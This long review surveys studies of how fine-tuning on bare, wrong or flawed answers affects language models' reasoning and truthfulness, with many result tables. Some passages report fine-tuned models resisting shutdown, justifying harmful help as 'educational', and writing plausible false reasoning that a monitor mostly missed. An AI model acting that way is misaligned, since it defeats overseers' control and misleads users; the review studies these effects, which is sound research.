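| Chemistry, Llama-R1-8B | 57 / 32 | 0 / 55 | 71 / 43 |
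| Chemistry, Nemotron-7B | 73 / 34 | 0 / 54 | 0 / 51 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 98 / 95 | 96 / 96 | 60 / 80 |
| GSM8K, Olmo-3-7B | 100 / 97 | 45 / 41 | 80 / 75 |
| GSM8K, Llama-R1-8B | 94 / 86 | 59 / 70 | 100 / 70 |
| GSM8K, Nemotron-7B | 100 / 95 | 99 / 92 | 100 / 93 |

On chemistry, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped producing valid traces in both formats, yet their accuracy rose by 17 to 25 points, so the training would have looked successful from the chemistry scores alone. With empty blocks, Qwen3-8B's valid reasoning rate fell to about 10% by step 400 of 2,000 and to zero by step 700.

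The effects on GSM8K, which was not part of the training, were much less uniform. Nemotron-7B barely changed, and Qwen3-8B lost valid reasoning only after training with empty blocks. The models mostly kept their reasoning on the programming tasks. The largest drop was from 91% to 69%, for Llama-R1-8B trained without a block.

Skipping the reasoning block doesn't seem to have lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K much. After training with empty blocks, 60.2% of its responses had valid reasoning, and 98.4% of these were right, which accounts for about 59 of the 79.5 points of accuracy. Another 18.2% broke off before finishing the reasoning trace and gave no usable final answer, so they presumably scored zero. The other 20 points must then have come from the 21.7% of responses with an empty block, so the model got about 93% of these right.

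The rise in unfinished traces, from 2% to 18%, matches almost all of the 16-point fall in accuracy. The model may have skipped the block mainly on easy problems, or it may have put its working after the block, as the training examples did. Either way, a missing trace is weak evidence that the model can no longer solve the problem.

The traces that remained were also about as good as before. Twist and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5-mini, check 100 of Qwen3-8B's valid GSM8K traces from before training and 100 from after. It judged 94% of the earlier traces and 92% of the later ones correct. The first-token explanation predicts this similarity, although the problems on which the model still reasoned may not be typical.

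Training on bare answers in other subjects can also damage reasoning. Twist and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and on code, using equally large datasets but only one seed. After training on mathematics with empty blocks, valid reasoning quickly disappeared on GSM8K and collapsed on chemistry, but much more of it remained on the programming tasks. Training on code did the most damage on the programming tasks. The loss was usually greatest on problems like the training data, but the collapse on chemistry shows that it can spread to other subjects. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, also lost its reasoning on chemistry in both formats.

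The amount of training pressure matters too. At lower learning rates, the models generally kept their reasoning for longer but learned less chemistry.

### Why the worse format differs between models

Training with an empty block harmed Qwen3-8B's reasoning on GSM8K more than training with no block did, but the reverse was true of Olmo-3-7B and Llama-R1-8B. In all three cases, the more harmful format was the model's default for responses without reasoning. Twist and colleagues don't establish why, but the way each model normally starts its reasoning suggests some explanations.

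Training on an empty reasoning block teaches a model to open the block and then close it immediately. Even before fine-tuning, Llama-R1-8B left the block out of 43% of its chemistry responses and 6% of its GSM8K responses. Training without a block would strengthen this tendency. Training with an empty block would instead teach the model to open one, and on a mathematics problem it could then fill the block as it did before fine-tuning. This would explain why its valid reasoning rate on GSM8K rose from 94% to 100% with empty blocks but fell to 59% without them.

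Qwen3-8B always opened a reasoning block before fine-tuning, so training it to open one could not help. It also has a built-in mode for answering without reasoning, which its default format marks with an empty block. Training on empty blocks may simply have made the model use this mode more often.

For Olmo-3-7B, the chat software inserts the marker that opens the reasoning block, so the model can't skip the block. But in one run without reasoning blocks in the training data, the model never closed the block in 55% of its GSM8K responses, and nearly all of these ended well before the length limit. The responses it trained on gave an explanation and an answer, then stopped without a closing marker, and the model may have done the same inside the open block. Some of the unclosed responses could contain the right answer where the scoring program didn't count it.

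This explanation for Olmo-3-7B fits the smaller loss with empty blocks, which include a closing marker. But when Twist and colleagues trained the model on complete traces written by GPT-5-mini, 78% of its GSM8K responses still failed to close the block, so a missing closing marker in the training data can't be the only cause. None of this explains why Nemotron-7B kept almost all of its reasoning on GSM8K in both formats.

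### When the steps remain but get worse

The first-token explanation also doesn't fully account for Llama-R1-8B's results. The model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86% to 70% in both formats, even though every response contained valid reasoning in the empty-block format and only 58.6% did in the other. So training on correct chemistry answers damaged something besides the model's tendency to start reasoning.

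Lobo and colleagues saw signs of this in 2024. They fine-tuned three models separately on medical exam questions, commonsense reading questions and GSM8K, and all three models got worse at working through GSM8K problems. None of the models had a marked reasoning block. Fine-tuning generally reduced step-by-step accuracy more in Llama-3-8B than in GPT-4.

The training responses in the medical and commonsense sets gave only the answer. The GSM8K responses included worked solutions, because Lobo and colleagues had struggled to improve the models' mathematics with bare answers. Because the subject changes along with the format, we can't separate their effects. The researchers explain Llama's larger losses by saying that smaller models overfit and need larger changes to their weights to learn a new task.

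The GPT models' results fit a shift from reasoning to direct answers. After fine-tuning, their accuracy generally improved when they answered immediately, but their step-by-step accuracy fell in many cases. Llama-3-8B, however, also got worse at answering GSM8K problems directly after training on medical or commonsense questions, so a change of format doesn't fully explain its losses.

The prompts in these tests also told the models to begin with "Step 1". The fine-tuned Llama model often did so, and in those cases it didn't skip the derivation, but it wrote poor steps, as in its repetitive response about the eye infection. Its answers also depended less on the steps after training on the medical or commonsense set, since cutting off the chain of thought changed them less often than before. GPT-4's results on this test hardly changed.

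### How much working is enough?

If missing steps cause part of the damage, shortening a solution might do harm even when some working remains. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* with 1,000 problems, mostly in mathematics. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on long solutions, which often included self-checking, and another on versions that GPT-4o had shortened to about 419 tokens each. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the average tokens per response in brackets.

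| Test | Untuned | Long solutions | Short solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 95.9 (252) | 94.9 (1,677) | 93.4 (290) |
| MATH, harder mathematics | 82.7 (496) | 90.2 (2,942) | 81.3 (392) |
| LogiQA, logic | 65.4 (414) | 73.9 (3,854) | 59.6 (208) |
| GPQA, graduate science | 50.0 (443) | 60.6 (4,318) | 53.5 (312) |
| ARC, school science | 93.3 (254) | 95.4 (1,856) | 80.6 (172) |
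| ZebraLogic, logic puzzles | 26.4 (683) | 37.0 (2,971) | 21.1 (529) |
| CRUX, predicting what code does | 69.3 (167) | 65.9 (2,359) | 52.1 (307) |
| HumanEval, writing code | 87.2 (173) | 87.8 (295) | 85.4 (226) |

Zhou and colleagues describe the short-solution model as consistently worse than the untuned one. It was worse on seven of the eight tests but 3.5 points better on GPQA. The largest losses were 17 points on CRUX and 13 on ARC, neither of which is a mathematics test.

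Length can't explain all of these changes. On CRUX, the short-solution model wrote almost twice as much as the untuned model but did far worse, while on GPQA it wrote less and did better. GPT-4o's rewriting also changed the style of the solutions, which could have had its own effect.

Short traces can work well if they are complete. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares training on the shortest of several full reasoning chains for each problem with training on a randomly chosen one. Training on the shortest chain gave scores on mathematics tests that were 2.8% higher in relative terms. The short chains had not been compressed afterwards, so they presumably contained the steps the model needed.

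Skipped steps in training solutions may harm reasoning more than brevity does. *Mind the Gap* (2025) used a program to fill in steps that mathematics solutions had skipped. Training on the filled-in solutions instead of the originals raised average accuracy on five unrelated logic tests by 3.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.0 point for a smaller Qwen model. The gains are small, and some of them probably came from fewer unusable responses.

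Leaving out the trace can be harmless for a model that never wrote one. *Leveraging Reasoning Model Answers to Enhance Non-Reasoning Model Capability* (2025) trained an ordinary model on a reasoning model's responses with the reasoning traces removed. The model did better on GSM8K, HumanEval and GPQA than one trained on the dataset's original responses. But such answers usually include a short explanation, so this is weaker evidence about bare answers.

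### How much of a wrong-answer effect could the format produce?

For some models, the bare-answer format could cause all of the damage seen after training on wrong answers. None of these experiments used deliberately wrong answers, yet Olmo-3-7B lost 55 points on GSM8K after training without a reasoning block, and Llama-R1-8B lost 16. Ali and Hossain's 22-point loss also came from training on correct bare answers. Similar losses after training on wrong answers would therefore be weak evidence that the errors caused the damage. Chemistry training changed Nemotron-7B's GSM8K score by only about two points, so a large loss after similar training on wrong answers would be much harder to attribute to the format.

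A control trained on correct answers can mislead if its format is even slightly different. Suppose a researcher trained Olmo-3-7B on wrong chemistry answers with no block, and trained the control on correct answers with an empty block. Even if the wrong answers had no effect, the first model would score about 33 points lower than the control on GSM8K. The same mismatch would make almost no difference to Llama-R1-8B's accuracy. With Qwen3-8B, the model trained on wrong answers would score about 17 points higher than its control.

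According to the first-token calculation, right and wrong bare answers initially push the model away from the reasoning block equally strongly, so they should lower the valid reasoning rate by similar amounts at first. Because they teach different answers, any difference between their effects should appear first in the accuracy of responses without reasoning, and a researcher who reports only overall accuracy could miss it. This prediction is less secure later in training, because wrong answers are harder to learn and may keep changing the model's weights after right answers have stopped doing so.

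## Does the damage reach tasks unrelated to the training data?

Fine-tuning a model on false answers in one subject often makes it give more false answers in others. It is much less clear that the model also reasons worse in those other subjects. In the largest controlled comparison, models trained on bad data scored only 1.5 points lower on general tests than models trained on good data.

Repeated misconceptions and reasoning errors are easy to confuse because both produce wrong answers. A model that says cracking your knuckles causes arthritis may just be repeating a common belief, whereas answering 18 to 24 − 5 is a mistake in a reasoning step. Studies of bad training data have mostly looked for repeated misconceptions.

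### The missing experiment

A researcher could separate the effect of wrong answers from the effect of missing working by training one copy of a model on each of the four kinds of example shown for the baker's problem, then testing all four copies on unrelated reasoning tasks. A brief search found no such experiment, but several studies cover parts of it. For example, *Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared training on correct reasoning traces alone with training that also included wrong-answer traces.

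| | Compares right and wrong answers? | Compares bare answers and working? | Tests unrelated reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* | Yes, always with working | No | Yes |
| Tian and colleagues | Partly, by adding wrong-answer traces to correct ones | No | Yes |
| *Fine-Tuned Thoughts* | Partly, by attaching wrong answers to rationales that don't fit them | Yes | Apparently not |
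| Twist and colleagues | No | Partly, with an empty or missing reasoning block | Yes |
| Domingues and colleagues | Yes | No | Only school mathematics, with reasoning mode off |

Adding the harm from missing working in one study to the harm from wrong answers in another does not reliably give the effect of bare wrong answers. The sum is valid only if wrong answers do the same harm with or without working, and the experiment that would test this is missing.

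The effect of the format also varies too much between models for this to work. In *Fine-Tuned Thoughts*, leaving out the rationales lowered Llama-3.1-8B's performance by 5.2% but slightly improved Ministral-8B's.

### Thirteen sets of bad data and three tests of ability

Domingues and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of bad responses. They trained eight models on each of thirteen datasets and tested every resulting model on three benchmarks. Only GSM8K tested written reasoning, using 200 school mathematics problems and a prompt that asked for a chain of thought. ARC-Challenge had 500 multiple-choice science questions, which the researchers scored by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the options, so the model wrote no reasoning. IFEval had 200 tasks that check whether a model follows instructions.

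The table shows the change from the untuned model in percentage points, averaged over the eight models. Brackets mark tests whose subject overlaps with the training data.

| Training data | GSM8K | ARC | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect answers about cars | −3.6 | −0.2 | +1.8 |
| Incorrect answers about careers | −3.1 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| Incorrect answers about education | −2.8 | −0.4 | −0.9 |
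| Incorrect answers about finance | −4.6 | −4.1 | −0.8 |
| Incorrect answers about law | −5.6 | −10.6 | −0.3 |
| Incorrect answers about science | −3.7 | (−1.9) | −3.6 |
| Bad medical responses | +1.5 | −4.4 | −0.2 |
| Bad mathematics responses | (−22.6) | −0.3 | +0.7 |
| Made-up facts | (+1.5) | (−0.2) | +0.8 |
| Flattery | +1.9 | (−0.3) | +1.8 |
| Bad responses about politics | +1.1 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
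| Insecure code | −2.6 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Malicious responses | −6.1 | (−4.1) | +0.4 |

Fine-tuning on wrong mathematics answers lowered the GSM8K score by 22.6 points and hardly changed the other two scores. The damage seems confined to mathematics, but neither of the other tests required written reasoning, so these models might still have done badly on a logic puzzle.

The effect on GSM8K was much smaller when the training data was unrelated to mathematics. All six sets of incorrect answers lowered the score, by an average of 3.9 points, or about 62 extra failures in 1,600 attempts (200 problems for each of eight models).

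The medical data doesn't fit this pattern, since it raised the GSM8K score by 1.5 points. Wang and colleagues created the six sets of incorrect answers, while Chen and colleagues created the medical set, along with the flattery and politics sets that also raised the score. The style of the responses may therefore matter as much as whether they are true, but style can't fully explain the results either, because Chen and colleagues' malicious set lowered the score by 6.1 points.

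Averaged over all the tests outside the training subject, the models trained on bad responses lost 1.36 points, while the controls, which were trained on good responses, gained 0.14. The bad content therefore probably caused most of the small loss.

But this average combines the three tests, so it can't show what happened to reasoning alone. If the controls for the six sets of incorrect answers also lost about four points on GSM8K and made up for it on the other two tests, the wrong answers would have done no harm to written reasoning.

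Almost all of the average loss comes from two models. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 points and Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9, while the other six gained about 0.3 on average. Gemma-3-4B is the smallest of the eight, but Ministral is larger than two models that gained, so size doesn't explain the difference.

The GSM8K test could also have missed some harm, because Domingues and colleagues cut responses off at 320 tokens. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, an untuned model wrote an average of 252 tokens per GSM8K problem, so that limit probably stops some good solutions before they reach the answer. If fine-tuning makes a model write less, fewer of its responses will be cut off, and its score could rise even if its steps got slightly worse.

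### False answers rose much more

False answers increased far more in the same experiment. Domingues and colleagues asked the models 400 factual questions, half of them from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Two judge models compared each response with a correct answer.

If $r$ is the share of false responses before fine-tuning and $r'$ is the share afterwards, their measure of the change is

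$$\Delta = \frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

$\Delta$ is the fraction of the possible increase in false responses that occurred. Llama-3.3-70B gave false responses about 18% of the time before fine-tuning and about 51% afterwards, averaged over the datasets. This rise of 33 points, out of a possible 82, gives a $\Delta$ of about 0.41. The model's average score on the three tests of ability fell by only 1.7 points.

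The contrast is even clearer in Qwen3-32B, whose share of false responses rose from about 28% to 46% while its average on the ability tests went up by 0.6 points. Across all the models, $\Delta$ averaged 0.254 after training on bad data and 0.029 in the controls, so fine-tuning alone can't explain the increase.

Models that lost more ability tended to give more false responses, but the correlation was weak (−0.27). A model can give a false response without making a mistake in a chain of reasoning. It may have forgotten the fact, or training may have made confident falsehoods more likely even though it could still state the truth.

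One sign of broader damage is that the share of responses the judges rated coherent fell for every model. For Qwen3-8B it fell by 26.5 points, even though the model's average ability rose by one point. These ratings came from prompts meant to bring out misbehaviour, so they don't show whether the model would also respond incoherently to a mathematics problem.

### When the model can think before it answers

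With reasoning mode off, these models could not catch a false answer by thinking first. In *Thought Crime*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-32B on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice with its reasoning switched off, then switched it back on for the tests. Their study also supplied some of the datasets in the collection by Domingues and colleagues.

Either the bad advice or the missing reasoning in the training data could have caused the misbehavior. To separate these causes, Chua and colleagues also trained a control model on similar data with correct medical advice. The control misbehaved much less often, which suggests that the bad advice was the main cause.

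Reasoning before answering did not prevent false answers. Chua and colleagues report a 45% increase in false responses on TruthfulQA after fine-tuning. The model also resisted shutdown 10% of the time, up from 0%.

In one reasoning trace, the model claimed that doctors normally prescribe five sleeping pills at once. If that were true, it would be reasonable to conclude that the dose was safe. The premise is false, but an untrained reader could easily miss the mistake. The trace would still count towards the valid reasoning rate.

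The model still had the correct information about the pills, although it produced arguments for the wrong answer in the usual conversation format. When Chua and colleagues replaced that format with one that presented the assistant as honest, the model identified the danger of the pills as often as it had before fine-tuning.

This is a serious failure for anyone who relies on the reasoning trace to check the answer. A monitoring model flagged 76% of the cases in which the model resisted shutdown, but it did poorly on the sleeping pill questions, where the reasoning sounded harmless. But these results are only weak evidence that the model would do worse on a mathematics or logic problem. Chua and colleagues say that their datasets preserve models' capabilities, which also suggests that the models can still solve such problems.

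### Do larger models lose more truthfulness?

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested how widely false answers spread beyond the training data. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code, and twelve open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters on either insecure code or reckless medical advice. For the code experiments, they trained controls on secure code.

GPT-4o scored 75.5% on TruthfulQA before fine-tuning, 83.0% after training on secure code (the control) and 63.5% after training on insecure code. The model trained on insecure code therefore scored 12 points below the untuned model and 19.5 points below the control. Because the control improved, comparing only with the untuned model would have understated the harm, whereas controls often make the effect of bad data look smaller.

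The open models varied more. After the medical training, 7 of the 12 scored significantly worse on TruthfulQA. For the code training, one table lists losses for 9 models in at least one run, but another gives a count of 7.

Larger models tended to lose more truthfulness after medical training. The correlation between size and loss was 0.72, so a straight-line fit on size explains about half of the variation between models. There were clear exceptions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost truthfulness after both kinds of training, while the medical data did not affect two versions of Qwen3-30B.

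With only twelve models, a few very large ones can also strongly influence the result. Two of the twelve were versions of DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between size and misbehaviour in general, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters.

Reasoning losses may follow a different pattern. Llama-3-8B generally lost more reasoning ability than GPT-4 in Lobo and colleagues' earlier experiments, although those used correct data and aren't directly comparable. If larger models lose more truthfulness while smaller ones lose more reasoning, a lower TruthfulQA score is a poor guide to how well a model can still solve problems. Schreiber and Goldstein didn't test mathematics or logic, so their results can't settle this.

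They also found that truthfulness usually dropped after the model had learned most of the task, which is late in training as measured by training loss but can be early as measured by steps. In medical training, the last checkpoint without a significant drop was at step 4 of about 40 for both DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-OSS-120B. By then, the training loss had already achieved 67% of its total improvement for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 72% for GPT-OSS-120B. A checkpoint counted as unaffected if its difference from the control wasn't statistically significant, so a small drop could already have been present.

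### What training on correct mathematics does to other subjects

To judge whether training on wrong answers damages unrelated reasoning, we also need to know how training on correct answers affects it. Work by Huan and colleagues (2025) suggested that supervised fine-tuning on mathematics improved performance in mathematics but transferred poorly to other subjects. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, reproduced this pattern, then trained for longer to see whether it would last.

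In one study, researchers fine-tuned pretrained models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The training data used 20,480 mathematics problems with long reasoning traces written by Qwen3-32B, and included only responses with the right final answer. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B-Base was much better at mathematics, but it had improved little on some other reasoning tests and had got worse at following instructions.

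Over eight passes, however, scores on several unrelated tests fell at first, then recovered and ended above where they had started. Ren and colleagues call this a dip-and-recovery pattern. It also appeared when they trained on code instead of mathematics, and when they used a constant learning rate.

Response length may help explain the dip. Responses grew sharply early in training, and scores tended to be lowest when responses were longest. At this stage, the models often kept returning to approaches that weren't working. Later, their responses got shorter and their scores rose. The models seem to have learned to write long traces before they could use them well.

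Repeating the data helped a lot. In one comparison, Ren and colleagues kept the number of training steps and examples per step the same. Qwen3-14B-Base scored 46.8% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, after one pass through all the data, and 59.9% after eight passes through an eighth of the data. The untuned model scored 44.1%, so someone who tried only the single pass would have concluded that mathematics training barely helps with science.

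Not every model recovered. InternLM2.5-20B started at 51.1% on IFEval and finished at 46.9%, and Ren and colleagues found that weaker models gained little or got worse. When training continued for sixteen passes over the data at a high, constant learning rate, scores eventually fell on most tests, including mathematics.

### Low-quality solutions

The quality of the solutions mattered too. Ren and colleagues also trained on their own responses with the reasoning traces removed, which left only a step-by-step summary and the answer, and on solutions from an existing dataset, NuminaMath, which they consider low-quality. These are the results for Qwen3-14B-Base, in percent:

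| Test | Untuned | Full traces | Traces removed | NuminaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, mathematics | 77.8 | 95.1 | 82.4 | 74.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 37.5 | 55.1 | 40.3 | 20.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond, science | 44.1 | 63.3 | 48.3 | 38.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, broad knowledge and reasoning | 61.8 | 74.4 | 69.1 | 59.0 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 64.2 | 68.9 | 71.7 | 52.8 |

Training on NuminaMath lowered all five scores, most of all in programming, which has little to do with the training data. Qwen3-8B-Base did even worse on that test, falling from 29.1% to 7.9%. But InternLM2.5-20B rose from 20.9% to 29.3% on GPQA-Diamond after training on low-quality solutions, perhaps because it had so much room to improve.

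These results come close to showing that training on bad mathematics solutions can damage unrelated reasoning, but they don't isolate the effect of wrong final answers. A low-quality solution can still reach the right answer. Qwen3-32B wrote the better solutions and the NuminaMath solutions came from elsewhere, so the two sets probably differ in style and in how fully they explain each step, as well as in correctness.

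Removing the traces did no harm in this experiment, probably because pretrained models have no established tendency to use a reasoning block. The shortened responses also kept their step-by-step solutions.

Training on correct data with full traces did make the models more willing to help with harmful requests, much more so than training on the same data without traces. In their reasoning, the models sometimes justified a harmful answer by saying it was for educational purposes. This resembles the reasoning about sleeping pills, although these models had trained only on correct mathematics. False justifications in traces are therefore weak evidence of training on wrong answers unless a matched control produces fewer of them.

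### How a temporary dip can look like lasting damage

Suppose a researcher trains one model on correct solutions and another on wrong-answer traces, then tests both on an unrelated task. Suppose also that both models go through the same changes, but the second needs twice as many steps because its data is harder to learn. If the first model scores $s(t)$ after $t$ steps, the second scores $s(t/2)$ after the same number.

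| Training steps | Correct solutions | Wrong-answer traces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 | 50 | 55 | +5 |
| 80 | 54 | 50 | −4 |
| 160 | 60 | 54 | −6 |
| 320 | 65 | 60 | −5 |
| 640 | 68 | 65 | −3 |

If the researcher stops at step 80, the wrong answers seem to have lowered the score by ten points compared with the untuned model and by four compared with the control. At step 40, wrong answers would look better than right ones. By step 640, both models score higher than they did at the start, and the one trained on wrong answers is behind only because it learns more slowly. A matched control therefore can't fully solve the problem if the researcher tests the models only once.

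Longer training might have changed the size of the losses reported in some studies of bad data, or even reversed some of them. Domingues and colleagues made one pass through each dataset, and Schreiber and Goldstein trained on code for only 43 steps. In the main experiments by Ren and colleagues, a single pass took 80 steps and the full training took 640. The datasets and batch sizes differ, so the step counts aren't equivalent.

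However, when Twist and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on chemistry with empty reasoning blocks, its reasoning on new chemistry questions had not recovered by the end of training. Full traces, unlike empty blocks, reward the model for writing out its steps, so more training on full traces gives it more practice at using those steps.

The loss of truthfulness also seems to develop differently from the dip. Schreiber and Goldstein could usually avoid a significant loss by stopping training early, while Ren and colleagues found that stopping early could leave a model at its worst. Testing both the wrong-answer model and its control at several points, until their scores level off, would show whether a gap in reasoning lasts.

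## Do wrong answers with full working do the same harm?

Worked solutions are usually still useful as training data when their final answers are wrong. In two large comparisons, models trained only on failed attempts scored close to or above models trained only on successful ones, and well above their own starting scores. But training on solutions full of invented formulas left one model worse than no training at all, and on one kind of number puzzle, training on failed attempts produced only about half the accuracy of training on successful ones.

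### One failed solution, line by line

In a GSM8K problem, Chelsea divides 24 kilos of sugar equally among 4 bags. One bag tears and loses half its sugar. How much sugar remains? The answer is 21 kilos.

*Shape of Thought* includes a failed solution to this problem by Gemma-2-27B-IT, an open model from Google. The table shows only the calculations, with tokens counted the same way as for the baker's problem.

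| Line | Check | Tokens | Tokens a correct solution would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 ÷ 4 = 6. | Sound. Each bag holds 6 kilos. | 6 | 0 |
| 6 ÷ 2 = 3. | Sound. The torn bag loses 3 kilos. | 6 | 0 |
| 6 − 3 = 3. | Sound. The torn bag keeps 3 kilos. | 6 | 0 |
| 3 × 3 + 3 = 12. | Wrong. The three whole bags hold 6 kilos each, so this should be 3 × 6 + 3 = 21. | 8 | 2 |
| Answer: 12 (end) | Copies the previous result correctly. | 4 | 1 |

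So 27 of the 30 tokens are correct. Of the remaining three, only the second 3 in the fourth line is itself a mistake. The other two follow from it, since 3 × 3 + 3 is 12.

Counting tokens understates the weight of the mistake, however, because the push on a token's score is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so less likely tokens get a larger push. In an invented example, the model gives the mistaken 3 a probability of 0.05 and each of the other 29 tokens 0.9. The mistake then gets a push of 0.95 and the others get 0.1 each, or 2.9 in total, so about a quarter of the total push goes to one token in thirty.

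A solution can also go wrong early and still contain good reasoning. Tian and colleagues include a failed solution to a problem about a graph of a car journey. The model reads each unit on the distance axis as 40 miles instead of 20, which doubles every later distance and gives a final speed of 64 miles per hour instead of 32. But almost every inference it makes from these numbers is valid. It counts the hours correctly, recognises that the graph shows a running total, adds up the separate stages as a check and divides the right quantities.

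Correct answers can come from worse reasoning than this. Another problem in *Shape of Thought* is to count the ways a student can choose four courses from six, if they must take English and at least one of the two mathematics courses. Gemma's failed attempt correctly split the problem into three cases (both mathematics courses, only algebra, only geometry) but counted 6 pairs of remaining courses instead of 3, which gave 15. Its successful attempt counted the first case three times and reached the right answer, 9, by luck.

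The researchers checked 20 attempts with wrong answers and 20 with right answers by two models. Of the wrong-answer attempts, 13 had only minor problems, while 6 of the right-answer attempts had faulty reasoning. The sample is small, but it suggests that sorting solutions by their final answers only roughly separates good reasoning from bad.

### Failed attempts against human-written solutions

In that check, researchers had Gemma-2-27B-IT attempt training problems 64 times each to see whether models can learn anything from failed attempts. Where possible, they picked one right and one wrong attempt per problem. They then fine-tuned three smaller models on the right attempts, the wrong attempts or human-written solutions.

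The problems came from four datasets: GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics), MBPP (short Python programs) and Countdown, in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Gemma failed so few GSM8K problems that each GSM8K training set had only 594 examples. Countdown has no human-written solutions.

The table shows each model's best accuracy during training, in percent. The untuned column gives the better of two scores, one with no solved examples in the prompt and one with four.

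| Test and model | Untuned | Human solutions | Wrong attempts | Right attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | 25 | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 69 | 70 | 69 | 70 |
| MATH, Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 19 | 23 | 22 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53 | 56 | 53 | 52 |
| MBPP, Gemma-2-2B | – | 22 | 26 | 29 |
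| MBPP, Llama-3.1-8B | – | 40 | 43 | 49 |
| MBPP, Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 28 | 45 | 47 |
| Countdown, Gemma-2-2B | 6 | – | 16 | 36 |
| Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | – | 21 | 38 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9 | – | 18 | 34 |

Training on wrong attempts beat training on human solutions in seven of the nine possible comparisons. Both exceptions involve Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics, which the model could already do fairly well. Every test used the same kind of problem as the training data, so these results don't show how the training affects unrelated tasks. The MBPP results are only loosely about reasoning, because the training responses were code without explanation.

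Picking the best score during training also makes some of the gains look more reliable than they are. Averaged over the whole run, Llama-3.1-8B scored 15% on MATH when trained on wrong attempts and 17% when trained on human solutions, the reverse of the order in the table. Gemma-2-2B's result is more reliable. Over five random seeds, the model averaged 16.2% with human solutions, 18.3% with wrong attempts and 22.3% with right ones.

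The human solutions seem to have done worse than the wrong attempts mainly because of how people write. Fine-tuning on human solutions that Gemma-2-27B-IT had reworded without changing the reasoning raised Gemma-2-9B's score on MATH from 30% to 37%, while the wrong attempts raised it only to 32%. On MBPP, the reworded solutions raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 28% to 46%, compared with 45% for the wrong attempts.

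*Shape of Thought* attributes this to the distance between the training text and what the model would write itself. This is plausible, but the rewording barely changed one measure of that distance. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, fell only from 4.00 to 3.87. The reworded solutions may have been easier to learn from for another reason, such as spelling out more of the argument.

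So wrong answers may do harm even where training on them gives better results than training on human solutions. The right attempts are a much better control because the same model wrote them in the same style. Training on them gave better results than training on the wrong attempts in eight of the twelve rows.

### How much nonsense can a solution contain?

The same researchers also asked Gemma-2-27B-IT to write solutions to MATH problems in which every step used invented formulas and bad reasoning. In one problem, 32 gallons of lemonade take 24 lemons, and the task is to find how many lemons 4 gallons take. The correct answer is 3. The flawed solution multiplies the ratio of lemons to gallons by the square root of 24, later divides by the cube root of 4, and arrives at 9.26 lemons.

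They mixed these solutions with right attempts in different proportions and trained Gemma-2-2B on each mixture.

| Share of nonsense solutions | Best accuracy on MATH | Loss at the start of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 0.57 |
| 25% | 18% | 0.55 |
| 50% | 14% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 12% | 0.58 |
| 100% | 8% | 0.59 |

After fine-tuning on nonsense alone, the model scored below 12%, the lower of its untuned scores, which it got with no solved examples in the prompt. So including full working doesn't prevent harm if the working is bad. Fine-tuning on ordinary wrong attempts gave a score of 19%, about the same as fine-tuning on a mixture that was a quarter nonsense.

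The last column shows that style can't fully explain the results either. The model could predict all five mixtures about equally well at the start, whereas human solutions had a starting loss of 0.86. Yet accuracy ranged from 23% down to 8%. A familiar style may help a model learn from a solution, but what it learns still depends on the steps.

Gemma wrote this nonsense on request and could presumably have solved the lemon problem correctly. These requested errors may therefore differ from its natural ones in kind as well as number.

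### Right and wrong attempts at the same set of problems

*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* tests natural errors on a larger scale. The researchers took right and wrong attempts by Qwen3-4B at 3,000 mathematics problems and trained four models on each set. The table shows average accuracy in percent on five mathematics tests and on three others: broad knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro), graduate science (GPQA-Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench). Each cell gives the score before training, after training on right attempts and after training on wrong attempts.

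| Model | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 / 26.5 / 25.9 | 17.1 / 23.5 / 23.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 / 42.8 / 43.2 | 27.4 / 37.3 / 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 / 39.2 / 38.0 | 23.7 / 34.7 / 34.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 / 29.2 / 26.7 | 25.7 / 32.2 / 31.3 |

Training on traces with wrong answers raised scores a great deal, even on tasks unrelated to the training data, and so did training on traces with correct answers. Models trained on wrong answers scored an average of one point lower in mathematics than those trained on correct answers, and the same in the other subjects.

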